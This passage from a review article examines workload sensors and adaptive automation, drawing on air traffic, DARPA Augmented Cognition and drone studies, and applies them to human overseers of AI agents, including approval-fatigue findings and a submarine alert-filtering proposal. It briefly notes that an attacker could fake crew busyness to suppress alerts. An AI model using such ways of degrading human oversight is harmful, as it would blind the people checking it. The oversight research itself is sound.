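When the index passed the threshold, the display hid non-critical alerts and any aircraft that were neither in the controller's sector nor due to cross it. It also put a blue background behind the label of the aircraft calling on the radio, and marked possible collisions with a shrinking box instead of blinking colours.

Twelve student controllers near the end of their training each worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptation on and one with it off, in random order. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. The adaptation switched on more often in heavy traffic, as intended (p = 0.04). With the adaptation on, the controllers were faster at actions such as handing an aircraft to the next sector (p = 0.045). They also rated their workload lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

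This is weak evidence. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the adaptation had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05. Aricò and colleagues ran seven such tests on twelve people. A strict correction for seven tests would lower the threshold to about 0.007, and none of the results would meet it. They also found a lower EEG index in heavy traffic with the adaptation on (p = 0.04), but the same index had triggered the adaptation, so it isn't an independent check. They did not report whether the controllers missed fewer conflicts between aircraft, which matters more for safety than how fast they used the menus.

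Even if the benefit is real, it may have nothing to do with the brain signal, because a clearer display could help anyone in heavy traffic. The study had neither a group that received the same display changes at random times nor a *yoked control* group, in which each person gets the sequence of help that someone else's brain activity triggered. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026) describes a study in which a yoked group improved about as much as people whose help was triggered by their own EEG. In the air traffic simulator, a simple count of aircraft might have triggered the display changes at about the same times.

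Hiding minor alerts frees the controller's attention for the rest, but it also removes information. The EEG signal does not indicate which alerts are safe to hide; the designers decided that in advance. If they misjudged an alert, an overloaded controller would be the least likely to notice the mistake.

### Other people, other days, other tasks

Aricò and colleagues calibrated their system on each controller just before the test. A system for everyday use would be far more practical if it also worked on new people, on later days and in different tasks.

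Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, reviewed 83 studies and found that 37% split their recordings at random into training and test data. Random splitting, like overlapping epochs, can put nearly identical pieces of signal in both sets. A classifier can then score well by recognising the person or the session instead of the workload.

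In simple tasks, some classifiers did very well on people they hadn't been trained on, and the best distinguished four levels of a letter-memory task with 98% accuracy. Results were much worse when people handled several tasks at once and only the pace changed, which is closer to an overseer's job. There, the best result for new people was 76% on two levels of a cockpit-like NASA test. In an air traffic task with four levels, accuracy was 55%, and the classifier couldn't tell the two busiest levels apart. A system would most need to distinguish those two levels to step in before the controller is overwhelmed.

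Pušica and colleagues found higher accuracy, 86% and 94%, in two multitasking studies that defined workload by ratings instead of pace. But most of the low ratings in the data behind the 94% result came from periods of rest, and it is easier to distinguish work from rest than a manageable workload from an overload.

Newer methods still transfer poorly to people outside the training data. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) reports an average improvement of about 5% over earlier methods on such people, including air traffic controllers. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) tested signals from wearable sensors on each of 21 people, training the model on the others each time. Accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so an employer couldn't assume that the method would work for a particular employee. Behavioural measures also transfer poorly. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload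 During Complex Multitasking* (2026), facial movements correctly identified new people's workload 43% of the time, and measures of task performance did so 51% of the time.

A person's signals also change from day to day, because the electrodes sit slightly differently and the person is more or less tired. Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022) ran a contest on this problem, described in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*. The data came from 15 people who did the NASA test at three levels of difficulty, in three sessions a week apart, according to *SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework*. Teams could tune their methods to each person but had to classify a third session they had not seen. *Predictions of task using neural modeling* reports that the winning entry was right 54% of the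 time. Guessing would have scored about 33%.

Transfer between tasks is harder still. In one study that Pušica and colleagues describe, classifiers reached 86 to 89% accuracy within each of three memory tasks but fell below chance when tested on another of the three. In a second study, a model trained on a memory task made predictions unrelated to the difficulty of a flight simulation. Transfer worked better between similar tasks, such as a memory task and mental arithmetic that also relied on memory (89%). An EEG classifier trained while an engineer reads a script may therefore not work when the engineer switches to tracing a network fault.

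### Outside the laboratory

Dehais, Duprès and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Pilot's Mental Workload Using ERPs and Spectral Power*, tested a cap with six dry electrodes, which need no gel, on 22 pilots in a light aircraft. Each pilot first watched an instructor fly a circuit of the airfield and then flew one. A classifier using continuous EEG distinguished watching from flying with about 71% accuracy. Classification based on the brain's responses to tones played over the headset was no better than chance. The 71% may not reflect workload alone, because the pilots always watched first and moved the controls only when they flew.

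*Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) cites changes in heart rate of up to 50% at work, compared with no more than 10% in laboratories. A threshold set in the laboratory could therefore set off alarms constantly at work. The larger changes aren't necessarily a clearer sign of mental load, since walking, lifting and arguing also raise heart rate.

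Kulkarni and Kuber reviewed 27 systems that measured people's state and responded to it, and found that 74% had operated only in the laboratory. The one field test involved a system for managing epilepsy. Research-grade EEG took a technician 15 to 30 minutes to set up, which is a long time to spend at the start of every shift. Electrodes worn in the ear are more convenient, and *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* reports accuracy above 70% with them, though only for telling low from high load in simple tasks such as arithmetic and finger tapping.

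*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the closest parallels to supervising several AI agents. Five aerospace students each controlled several drones searching for wildfires while the mission became steadily harder. A combination of EEG and eye tracking had an average correlation of 0.73 with an index of task activity. That is encouraging, but it accounts for only about half of the variation, and five students are too few to show how well it would hold for others.

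### When overload is rare

Accuracy figures also don't show how well a gauge will work in practice, because experiments often give people about as much hard work as easy work, while a well-staffed team should seldom be overloaded.

Suppose the engineer is overloaded for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or 5% of the time. A gauge checks her state once a minute and is right 75% of the time, whether or not she is overloaded. It detects 18 of the 24 overloaded minutes, but it also raises false alerts in 114 of the other 456 minutes. Of its 132 alerts, 86% are false.

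In general, if *p* is the share of time she is overloaded and *a* is the gauge's accuracy in both states, the share of alerts that are false is:

(1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + pa]

| Share of time overloaded | False alerts at 75% accuracy | False alerts at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 20% | 57% | 31% |
| 5% | 86% | 68% |
| 1% | 97% | 92% |

Even with a sensor that is 95% accurate, half of the alerts would be false if an overseer were overloaded 5% of the time. A higher alert threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more real overload. If it cut false alerts to 2% of ordinary minutes and caught half of the overloaded ones, the overseer would get about 9 false alerts and 12 correct ones in an eight-hour shift, and the sensor would miss the other 12 minutes of overload.

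The harm from a false alert depends on how the system responds. Highlighting a label does little harm, but if the system approves routine deletions itself, the 114 false alerts keep her from reviewing those deletions for nearly two hours when she was able to do so.

### High workload and missed errors

Even a perfect workload gauge wouldn't show whether the engineer had missed an error, because people can work hard and still do well. In Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment, the consequence screen raised workload ratings but led to fewer unsafe approvals, so a gauge that matched those ratings would have flagged the better reviewers. In Hamann and colleagues' study, pilots set more wrong headings at the hardest level but responded to altitude drifts about as quickly as before.

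People also miss errors when they have too little to do. In the study by Dehais and colleagues, pilots in the low-workload condition watched the instructor fly, and an overseer on the loop also mostly watches. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after fifty prompts than at the start. Nobody measured their brain activity, but clicking through familiar prompts is probably not demanding, so an overload gauge might have given no warning.

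*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) concludes that current monitoring systems don't reliably distinguish underloaded controllers from overloaded ones. One reason may be that theta waves can strengthen with drowsiness as well as with effort. Another is that the signals don't always keep rising with demand. Activity at the front of the brain may fall at very high workload, possibly because people tire or give up. A system that mistook boredom for overload could make things worse by taking work away from an engineer who already had too little to do.

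Other errors have nothing to do with the overseer's state. Even when rested and attentive, she may approve harmful code if the prompt doesn't show it. A workload gauge directly helps with only one of the five requirements for effective oversight, which is attention.

A more direct approach is to look for the brain's response to danger. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes classifiers that use EEG to detect whether passengers in an automated car perceive danger. On a day that was not in the training data, the best model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and safe situations) of 77%. A similar system might detect that an overseer has noticed a problem before she acts on it. But if it detected nothing, she could have missed an error, or there could have been none. To measure how many errors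 she misses, her employer has to know where some of them are, for example by planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did.

### Measuring the situation instead of the person

If body sensors are this unreliable, it may be better to measure the overseer's surroundings. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose this for submarines in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. A technician on watch helps track other vessels and plan weapon use. In their scenario, the technician also monitors security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. Many alerts come from harmless faults that the crew can't fix at sea, so the technician learns to ignore them.

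The submarine already records much of what makes a watch demanding. Under the proposed rules, load is high if there is a torpedo in the water, the vessel is at periscope depth, it is tracking more than 15 contacts, or it has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. Load is low if the vessel is running deep or on a training exercise. Nobody has to wear a sensor or recalibrate it when the watch changes.

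When the technician's load is high, the system shows fewer low-value alerts and handles more of them itself. For the rest, it can ask the technician to check only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning or to audit all of it. It can also pass an alert to experts on shore if the submarine can communicate. Conklin and colleagues keep a separate estimate of exposure to cyberattack, which rises when outside connections are active. The system should therefore show more alerts during a routine communications window, when the technician may have little to do and the risk of intrusion is high, and fewer during a torpedo attack with no outside connection.

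This approach avoids electrode noise and the delay of a 30-second average, but it measures demand rather than workload. Fifteen contacts may be easy for a rested veteran and too much for a tired newcomer, but the rules treat both alike. An attacker might also try to make the crew appear busy so that the system hides alerts. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals partly for this reason, although the system they describe still uses alert volume as an input. They would keep a record of everything the AI handled and regularly make the technician review a sample to catch wrongly hidden alerts.

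The proposal is untested. Conklin and colleagues describe its central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis, and say the thresholds still need calibration against recorded data.

A company could try the same idea on the engineer without a submarine's instruments. It already logs how many requests arrive and how long she takes over each, so it can calculate her load before a queue builds up. It could then plant known errors among the requests to see whether she misses more as her load rises, and whether an EEG cap predicts those misses better than the logs do.

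## What did the DARPA Augmented Cognition program show?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, made the best-known attempt to turn workload sensors into working aids. Its Augmented Cognition program began in the early 2000s and aimed for a tenfold increase in the information a person in combat could manage. The first phase tested whether sensors could track workload. In the second, four companies built prototypes that sensed an operator's state and changed the task in response. The headline gains ranged from 108% to 642%.

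### Twenty gauges and a simulated warship

In March 2003, 11 research groups brought 20 cognitive state gauges to an office in San Diego for four days. Eight people wore them in different combinations while they played Warship Commander, a game the organisers wrote for the program. Players identified aircraft approaching a ship, warned threatening ones that crossed a line, and shot down those that ignored the warning. A new wave of 6, 12, 18 or 24 aircraft arrived every 75 seconds. Some rounds contained more ambiguous aircraft, which took extra steps to check. In others, players also had to remember spoken reports about the ship's condition.

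St. John, Kobus and colleagues report in *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment* that 11 of the 20 gauges responded to at least one of these three sources of difficulty. They also calculated how many players' readings followed the number of aircraft, with an average correlation above 0.3.

| What the gauge recorded | Share of players whose readings followed the number of aircraft |
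|---|---|
| Mouse clicks | 100% |
| Pressure on the mouse | 100% |
| EEG, best continuous gauge | 100% |
| EEG responses to messages in the game (three gauges) | 100% each |
| Near-infrared imaging of the forehead (two gauges) | 75% and 63% |
| Pupil size | 57% |
| Arousal, from heartbeat or sweating (three gauges) | 0%, 0% and 17% |

The arousal gauges did not detect any of the three kinds of difficulty. One explanation is that mistakes in the game had no serious consequences, so players may have been busy without being stressed. These gauges might do better in real combat, but the experiment gives no evidence that they would.

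The mouse did as well as the best brain measures because more aircraft require more clicks. Alan Gevins and Michael Smith, two brain researchers, discussed this problem in a commentary in *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)* (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003), the full report on the tests. They described an imaginary "workload gauge" made of light sensors on the screen, a click counter and a microphone near the player. Harder rounds put more on the screen, needed more clicks and made more noise, so this gauge could have followed workload without measuring anything about the player's mind. The experiment didn't show how much a brain gauge would add to what the screen, mouse and microphone already revealed, and Gevins and Smith called its scientific results ambiguous.

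They were also wary of near-infrared imaging, and cited occasional reports of higher brain oxygen readings in dead people than in some healthy ones.

The sample was also small. Of 32 planned sessions, 25 produced usable data, and one player stopped because the equipment hurt. Some players had practised the game for about two hours and others for more than a hundred, so it is harder to tell whether differences between players came from the gauges or from skill.

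### Four prototypes

For the second phase, DARPA assigned each company a "bottleneck" in human thinking to reduce. The target was a 100% improvement for attention, sensory input and executive function (the mental control needed to switch between tasks), and 500% for working memory. Each system also had to classify the operator's state with at least 90% accuracy, detect a change within two seconds and respond within a minute. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) describes the results.

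| Company and task | Sensors | Main mitigation | Participants | Headline gain | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell: soldier on foot in a simulated city | EEG, heart, pupils, sweating | Belt that vibrates in the direction to walk | 12 or 13 | 380% | Ambushes |
| DaimlerChrysler: driver on real roads | EEG, seat posture, vehicle data | Delaying commands | 5 | 108% | Speed and accuracy of responses to spoken commands |
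| Lockheed Martin: simulated missile control | EEG, pupils, heart, sweating | Holding back non-urgent alerts | 12 or 15 | 642% | Score for sending missiles in flight to new targets |
| Boeing: simulated control of 12 drones | EEG, heart, pupils | Clearer map, sound cues and suggested next steps | 3 | 241% | Bombs on target |

Two of the sample sizes are uncertain. Morrison and colleagues report 15 volunteers in Lockheed Martin's study in one place and 12 in another, and the statistical test is consistent with 12. They report 13 for Honeywell's ambush result, but Honeywell's own paper reports 12.

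DaimlerChrysler's test was the most realistic. Five company test drivers drove a Mercedes on public roads around Stuttgart while listening to briefings, doing navigational arithmetic and acknowledging commands. If a driver was already occupied with a briefing or a sum, the system held back the next command. It could also switch a command between sound and a visual display.

Lockheed Martin's volunteers were company employees, not missile experts. They redirected simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles as new targets appeared, remembered which missile was heading where, and answered questions in a chat window. The system used pupil size to estimate overall mental load and EEG to classify the load as mainly verbal or spatial. It then postponed less urgent messages until the volunteer had more capacity.

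Boeing tested three highly trained engineers from the company and the US Air Force. They had to match drones to targets before the drones flew past, while dealing with faults in the aircraft. When the sensors indicated a high load and the software counted a growing backlog of tasks, the system partly faded the background map and marked the most urgent next action.

### How Honeywell's Communications Scheduler worked

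The Honeywell system comes closest to the problem of an overseer with too many messages. Its participants, all men who had played shooting games, led a platoon through a virtual city. They navigated, fought and answered a heavy stream of radio messages. Anyone who missed one of the few vital messages, such as an order to wait at a bus stop, walked into an ambush.

*Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2005) explains how the Communications Scheduler handled this stream. Messages were high priority if they were both urgent and critical to the mission, medium if they were only critical, and low otherwise. When the software estimated that the soldier's workload was high, it could send low-priority messages to a tablet computer for later while drawing attention to urgent ones. After playing a message aloud, the scheduler checked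 two EEG gauges for signs that the soldier had had enough spare attention to understand it. If either gauge suggested otherwise, the scheduler could present an urgent message more insistently. It could also delete outdated messages.

Participants responded correctly to 57 of 143 messages without the scheduler and 114 with it. They also answered more questions about the mission afterwards, 49 of 84 with the scheduler compared with 22 without it. Their average time to finish the route rose from 469 to 965 seconds because more of them heard and obeyed the orders to wait. A commander would consider that an improvement, although it would look like a failure if judged on speed alone.

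The system used a very permissive rule for detecting high workload, counting it as high if any one of three gauges was high: an EEG measure of engagement, a "stress" gauge that combined several body signals, or an arousal meter based on the heartbeat. In the warship test, the arousal meter had not tracked the number of aircraft for any player. It may have worked better in a simulated firefight, but under this rule it could trigger help by itself. If three independent gauges were each wrongly high 10% of the time, the system would give a false alarm 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

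### What the percentages measure

Honeywell's 380% comes from a second scenario, in which participants had to escape through unfamiliar streets. The 12 participants walked into 19 ambushes without aids and 5 with them. Nineteen is 380% of 5, but the usual description of this change would be a 74% fall.

These counts don't support Morrison and colleagues' description of the result as nearly four times as many ambushes *avoided*. If, hypothetically, each participant could have met four ambushes, or 48 in all, they would have avoided 29 without aids and 43 with them, an increase of 48%.

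The belt may not account for all of the improvement either. In the same scenario, participants had to arrange a medical evacuation by radio. Those with aids also had software that filled in much of the evacuation form, which left them more attention for the route.

The other figures depend heavily on how badly people did without help. An operator who goes from one successful retargeting to seven improves by 600%, while one who goes from ten to sixteen improves by only 60%, although both gain six successes. Lockheed Martin's 642% therefore shows a large improvement on a task that people found very hard without help, but it doesn't show what happened to the alerts that had to wait.

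These percentages measure how much better participants did at particular tasks after the software had rearranged those tasks, not a general gain in thinking. All four companies reported an improvement in working memory, for example, but each measured something different. DaimlerChrysler's 103% was based on responses to spoken commands, Honeywell's 155% on recall of how many soldiers and how much ammunition a participant had counted, Lockheed Martin's 642% on missile retargeting, and Boeing's 680% on missed drone faults.

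Morrison and colleagues write that DaimlerChrysler met all its performance goals, but their own results list a 72% gain for visual commands against a goal of 100%, and a 103% gain for working memory against a goal of 500%. They reasonably consider the 72% gain remarkable because driving already occupies the eyes, but it is still below the goal.

Boeing's statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from only three engineers. If an aid has no effect, each person is as likely to do worse with it as better, so the chance that all three improve is one in eight, or 0.125, which is too high to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Boeing reported significant results because its test used six comparisons, presumably two for each engineer. Two results from the same person are not independent, so the test shows at most that these three engineers did better. The company also refined its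 gauges and aids over a series of experiments, and the reported results come from a subset of the data.

### Did the sensors make the difference?

Each company compared its full system with no help at all. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, they could not tell in several cases whether the gains came from responding to the operator's mental state or from more advanced automation and a better interface. The air traffic study by Aricò and colleagues leaves the same doubt.

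Some of the aids would probably help operators even when they are not overloaded. Boeing's 680% gain, for example, came from a window that listed all current aircraft faults in order of priority.

A third Honeywell scenario gives more direct evidence. Participants looked for enemy soldiers in surveillance photographs for half an hour, and targets were rare for the middle twenty minutes. Honeywell expected attention to flag, at which point software would draw a yellow box around possible targets. But the participants who worked without the software were as accurate at the end (66.2%) as the group had been at the start (65.8%). Participants with the software reached 85%, although the software alone was right only 68% of the time. The combination was clearly better than either alone, but it can't have worked by reversing a decline in accuracy, because accuracy didn't decline without the software.

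Sensing would matter more if leaving the aids on did harm. Morrison and colleagues warn that continuous use of Honeywell's aids would reduce soldiers' situation awareness and knowledge of their surroundings. This is plausible, since a soldier who follows a vibrating belt has little reason to learn the streets, and a leader who lets software arrange an evacuation may know less about the casualties. Dorneich and colleagues give the same reason for switching the aids on only when workload is high. But neither of the main Honeywell scenarios included a group whose aids stayed on throughout, so the experiments did not measure this harm. They also did not test whether a simple rule, such as "turn the belt on in unfamiliar streets", would have worked as well as the sensors.

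Most of the gauges were reported to be at least 90% accurate, but this doesn't show that they could distinguish a busy operator who is coping from one who is about to make a mistake. Honeywell got its 98% figure by checking the gauges afterwards against moments when the scenario was supposed to be demanding. The first scenario alternated firefights with waits of up to three minutes, and the researchers had deliberately made these two extremes easy to tell apart. The game software could also detect the start of a firefight without the gauges.

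### An hour to put on

The prototypes were far from ready for daily use. All four companies needed about an hour to fit the sensors for each session. Calibration took another 10 to 45 minutes per run, and sometimes the researchers had to repeat it for each gauge. Reusing one person's calibration for another gave consistently worse EEG results.

EEG signals also differed between people more than the designers had allowed for. Some teams looked for the relevant brain activity in fixed frequency bands. In about one participant in five, the activity fell outside those bands, so the filter removed the signal the gauge needed. Researchers also noticed participants' bands shifting within a single session, after 40 minutes to 3 hours, but they described this as an informal observation and did not know the cause.

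This would be a serious burden on an eight-hour shift. If the system needed calibrating at the start and again every three hours, fitting and calibration would take 1.5 to 3.25 hours.

Lockheed Martin's system performed much worse if even one sensor failed, and a user who didn't know about the failure would keep expecting help that no longer came. Users could also find a working system confusing, because the conditions that turned an aid on were usually different from those that turned it off. Morrison and colleagues warn that if operators don't understand why the display is changing, the changes themselves can disrupt their work.

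Fast detection was less useful than DARPA's targets implied. The gauges detected some changes in under a third of a second, but mental load can rise and fall within a minute. Morrison and colleagues doubted that a system should respond to every such change and called for research on timing. They also noted that the prototypes were mostly reactive, helping only once a person was overloaded or nearly so.

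Despite all this, the report calls the second phase an "unqualified success" on the grounds that every bottleneck improved in at least one prototype, the systems detected high load and responded in time, and performance rose by more than DARPA had asked. The claim is reasonable if success means showing that engineers could connect the sensors, software and aids and make them run together.

The report also concludes that cognitive state gauges are "necessary, but not sufficient". All four companies found that they also needed information about the situation to decide which aid to offer and when to withdraw it. The evidence supports "not sufficient" but not "necessary", because no company tested its aids with situational information alone.

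### From the laboratory to Fort Dix

The third phase was supposed to take the prototypes into the field. Boeing still had to show that one operator could do the work of three, a central promise of the program. Lockheed Martin planned to fit its sensors into a single helmet, and DaimlerChrysler wanted to divide work among a vehicle crew according to each member's state.

In Honeywell's laboratory work for the US Army, software responded to the soldier's workload. In a 2006 field evaluation, a human leader instead saw the workload readings of subordinates and decided whether to change the flow of information to them. According to *Augmented Cognition Transition* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2009), this suited the Army, which saw the readings as a way for commanders to judge whether their troops were ready for combat. Soldiers with digital radios can spread out across a city, so their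 leader can no longer see who looks exhausted.

This arrangement leaves the decision with a person, who can consider things the sensors miss. It also gives the commander one more thing to watch. On the map display, a symbol for each soldier showed low, medium or high workload, or a fault in the system.

The next trials were very small. In July 2007, at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the team recorded one squad leader during a six-hour exercise. The heart sensor's battery died before the end, so the analysis used EEG alone. Researchers chose four periods, 31 minutes in total, when the signal was good and the squad leader was not moving much. In two of them he was planning or leading an attack, and in the other two he was waiting or sitting quietly. The software distinguished high from low workload with over 80% accuracy.

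That result shows that EEG can work under a helmet in the field, which was the purpose of the test. It is much weaker evidence that EEG can identify overload, because the test compared leading an attack with sitting still. The researchers also trained and tested the software on the same mission, so the figure doesn't show how well it would work on other days or with other soldiers.

In March 2008, the team tried dry electrodes on two special forces soldiers at Aberdeen, Maryland. Each led two mock raids of roughly 70 to 90 minutes under fire from soap bullets. The classifier averaged 0.75 at separating high from low workload, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Combining ten seconds of readings raised this to 0.87. Neither trial measured whether commanders made better decisions with the readings than without them.

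Dorneich and colleagues concluded in 2009 that field tests had not yet produced enough data to build models that would work reliably across different conditions and times. They called for long studies that also recorded sleep, stress and fatigue. Their report describes a plan for how small units might use the system, but the equipment was still in trials.

By then, the Pentagon was cancelling some of the weapons projects meant to adopt the technology. It ended the joint drone program behind Boeing's prototype in 2006. In 2009 it cancelled Future Combat Systems, the Army modernisation program that Honeywell's soldier equipment was supposed to complement. These decisions removed likely customers, but they had other causes, so they are not evidence that the sensors failed.

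Military researchers kept pursuing the idea. DARPA later used EEG to speed up searches through images, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory adopted the basic cycle under the name "sense, assess, augment". The 2026 submarine proposal by Conklin and colleagues relies on the situational information that DARPA's four companies found essential.

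## Does adapting the automation to the operator's state improve supervision?

DARPA's contractors compared operators who had both sensors and aids with operators who had neither, so the sensors' contribution remained unclear. To isolate it, researchers have to give some operators the same help at times unrelated to their state. A few experiments have done this, and others have compared sensors with simpler ways of deciding when an operator needs help.

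### What can switch the help on

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe four basic triggers for adaptive automation: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals and models that predict workload. Designers can also combine them. In adaptable automation, the operator makes the choice instead. For the engineer who supervises server agents, the options might look like this:

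| Trigger | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A security alarm puts routine requests on hold | Requires no measurement of the engineer | Designers must foresee the event, and it may not overload her |
| Performance | She misses two planted errors | Responds to actual mistakes | Takes time to measure and may add another task |
| Physiology | Her EEG index passes a threshold | Can respond quickly, even when she isn't typing | Noise, calibration and false alerts |
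| Model | Software predicts overload from her open tasks | Can act before she falls behind | Usually treats everyone alike |
| Her own choice | She presses a button to slow the agents | She knows what will happen and why | Adds a decision when she is busiest |

Adaptive automation can reduce workload even with a simple trigger, such as traffic density. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues (1997) in which military air traffic controllers used software that worked out the best descent path for each aircraft. Pupil and heart measurements indicated lower workload when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time or only in light traffic. The researchers used these measurements only to assess workload, not to switch the software on.

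Using an aid takes effort, which may explain why constant help was more demanding than occasional help. In an extreme case, if air traffic control changes the runway during the last minutes of a descent, an airline crew may have to reprogram the flight computer just when they are busiest.

Adaptive automation, which changes by itself, can surprise and confuse the operator, while adaptable automation, which waits for instructions, gives an overloaded person another decision to make. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend two compromises for early systems. The software can ask permission before it helps, which keeps the operator in the loop for that decision, or announce that it will help unless the operator objects, which keeps the operator on the loop. In emergencies that threaten the crew, they say the system may act without asking.

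### Why a fair test needs badly timed help

Automation that adapts to the operator's state may help because of what it does, when it does it, or simply because it breaks up the task. *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998) cites an experiment in which six pilots did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control on a fixed schedule. They tracked better when it switched every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60. Nine people in a second experiment showed the same advantage but rated the 15-second schedule as harder work. Neither system measured the operator's state, so an adaptive system that switches often could improve tracking even if its sensors were useless.

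Researchers can check for this by giving a comparison group help at random times, or by using a yoked control. For example, if sensors switch on help for one engineer at minutes 12, 31 and 50 of a test, her yoked partner gets help at the same minutes, whatever his own sensors show. Both receive the same amount of help and the same number of interruptions, but only her help is timed to her own state.

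If a burst of requests arrives at minute 12 in both tests, it probably overloads both engineers, so the yoked partner's help is well timed too. If the two do equally well, a simple count of requests might have been enough to trigger the help. This could explain why a yoked group gained about as much as the adaptive group in the study that Kulkarni and Kuber describe.

Random help will often miss the burst, so an advantage over random help shows that timing matters, but not that the timing has to come from a brain signal. Badly timed help may also do harm, which would make well-timed help look better than it is. A complete test therefore also includes people who get no help and, ideally, people whose help is timed by a simple rule about the task.

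### Prinzel's tracking experiment

Prinzel randomly divided 36 students into three groups of 12. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross in the centre of a screen, while counting the high tones in a stream of mostly low ones. Software could take over the joystick task but not the counting.

For the adaptive group, an EEG index controlled the switching:

E = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

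Each term is the power in one frequency band. Beta waves, at 13 to 22 cycles a second in this study, tend to strengthen when people are alert. The software averaged the index over 20 seconds, updated it every two seconds, and compared it with the average recorded while the person sat quietly. It took over the tracking when the index was above that baseline and handed the task back when the index was below it. This was meant to relieve people who were working hard and re-engage those whose attention was drifting.

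The yoked group received the same sequence of switches as the adaptive group. The random group received a similar number of switches at random times. Everyone did two 16-minute trials. In one, Prinzel reversed the rule for the adaptive group, so the software took over when engagement was low and handed the task back when it was high.

| Group | Average tracking error | Average workload rating |
|---|---|---|
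| Adaptive | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Yoked | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | 10.45 | 88.5 |

These averages combine both trials. The adaptive group under the normal rule had the lowest tracking error of any combination of group and rule. This is useful evidence because the reversed rule used the same sensors and automation. The overall difference in tracking between the three groups only just reached significance (p ≈ 0.049), but there was stronger evidence that the rule's effect depended on the group (p ≈ 0.014).

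US Air Force researchers Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell later objected to experiments of this kind because the system switched on and off the same task that the researchers scored. Switching might then affect the score directly, for example if the circle is already centred whenever a person takes over. But the yoked group had the same switches, so any such effect should have appeared in both groups. The tone-counting scores also help answer the objection, because people always did that task themselves. The adaptive group scored 94.3 on it under the normal rule and 83.3 under the reversed rule, while the other groups scored between 84.3 and 87.3.

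The tasks stayed about equally difficult throughout, so the adaptive group's help can't simply have coincided with busy periods. This makes the experiment unusually good evidence that a person's own state can be a useful trigger for help. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because participants could ignore the circle while the software controlled it, whereas an overseer has to notice when the software goes wrong. Nobody did the whole trial by hand, so the study doesn't show whether adaptive help was better than no help.

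### Drones that waited for their operator

Wilson and Russell (2007) tested a more realistic task in *Performance Enhancement in a UAV Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. Ten people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to search radar images and mark targets before each drone reached its weapons release point, or miss the chance to strike. Operators also had to keep track of vehicle faults.

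Software trained on each operator's physiological signals estimated when the workload was high, then halved the drone's speed, which doubled the time left to mark the targets. Successful weapon releases rose from 30% without this help to 80% with it. Slowing the drone at random times helped far less, and it made the stronger operators perform worse. One possible reason is that a drone slowed during a quiet spell may reach its target at the same time as the next one, creating a new busy period.

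Russell (2005) reported a similar result in *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*. State-triggered help reduced missed weapon releases by 67%, while operators helped at random times did no better than those without help. In the 2007 study, misses fell by 71%, from 70% to 20%. The two experiments came from the same laboratory and used closely related tasks, so they don't show that the benefit would carry over to other kinds of supervision.

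Wilson and Russell also tried leaving the help on once the sensors had triggered it, and the results did not differ significantly from those with continuous sensing. Ten people are too few to rule out a real difference, but continuous sensing may add little if a system only has to recognise the start of a difficult period. In this task, the arrival of a radar image could have marked that start. A rule such as "slow down when two images are waiting" would have been a more demanding comparison than random timing.

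Most importantly, the sensors in the experiment helped operators by slowing the machine down, rather than by making anyone think faster. An operator who needs 90 seconds to mark the targets will fail if the drone arrives in 60 seconds and succeed if it arrives in 120. Slowing the agents shortens the engineer's queue in the same way.

A ship's crew can't slow an incoming missile, and a real drone may not be able to halve its speed without stalling. Even if it could, it might spend twice as long within range of the air defences it was sent to attack. The jump from 30% to 80% is therefore weak evidence about situations in which someone else sets the pace.

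But if waiting caused no loss, the drones could fly slowly for the whole mission and nobody would need a sensor. Sensing is most useful when waiting is possible but causes a large loss. The earlier example of the 75% accurate gauge shows how large. In an eight-hour shift with 24 minutes of overload, the gauge gave alerts in 132 minutes, and 18 of those were minutes of overload. Let *c* be the loss from slowing the agents for one minute, and *b* the loss that slowing them prevents in one minute of overload.

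Compared with never slowing the agents, the gauge is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of all its alerts:

18b > 132c, so b > 7.3c

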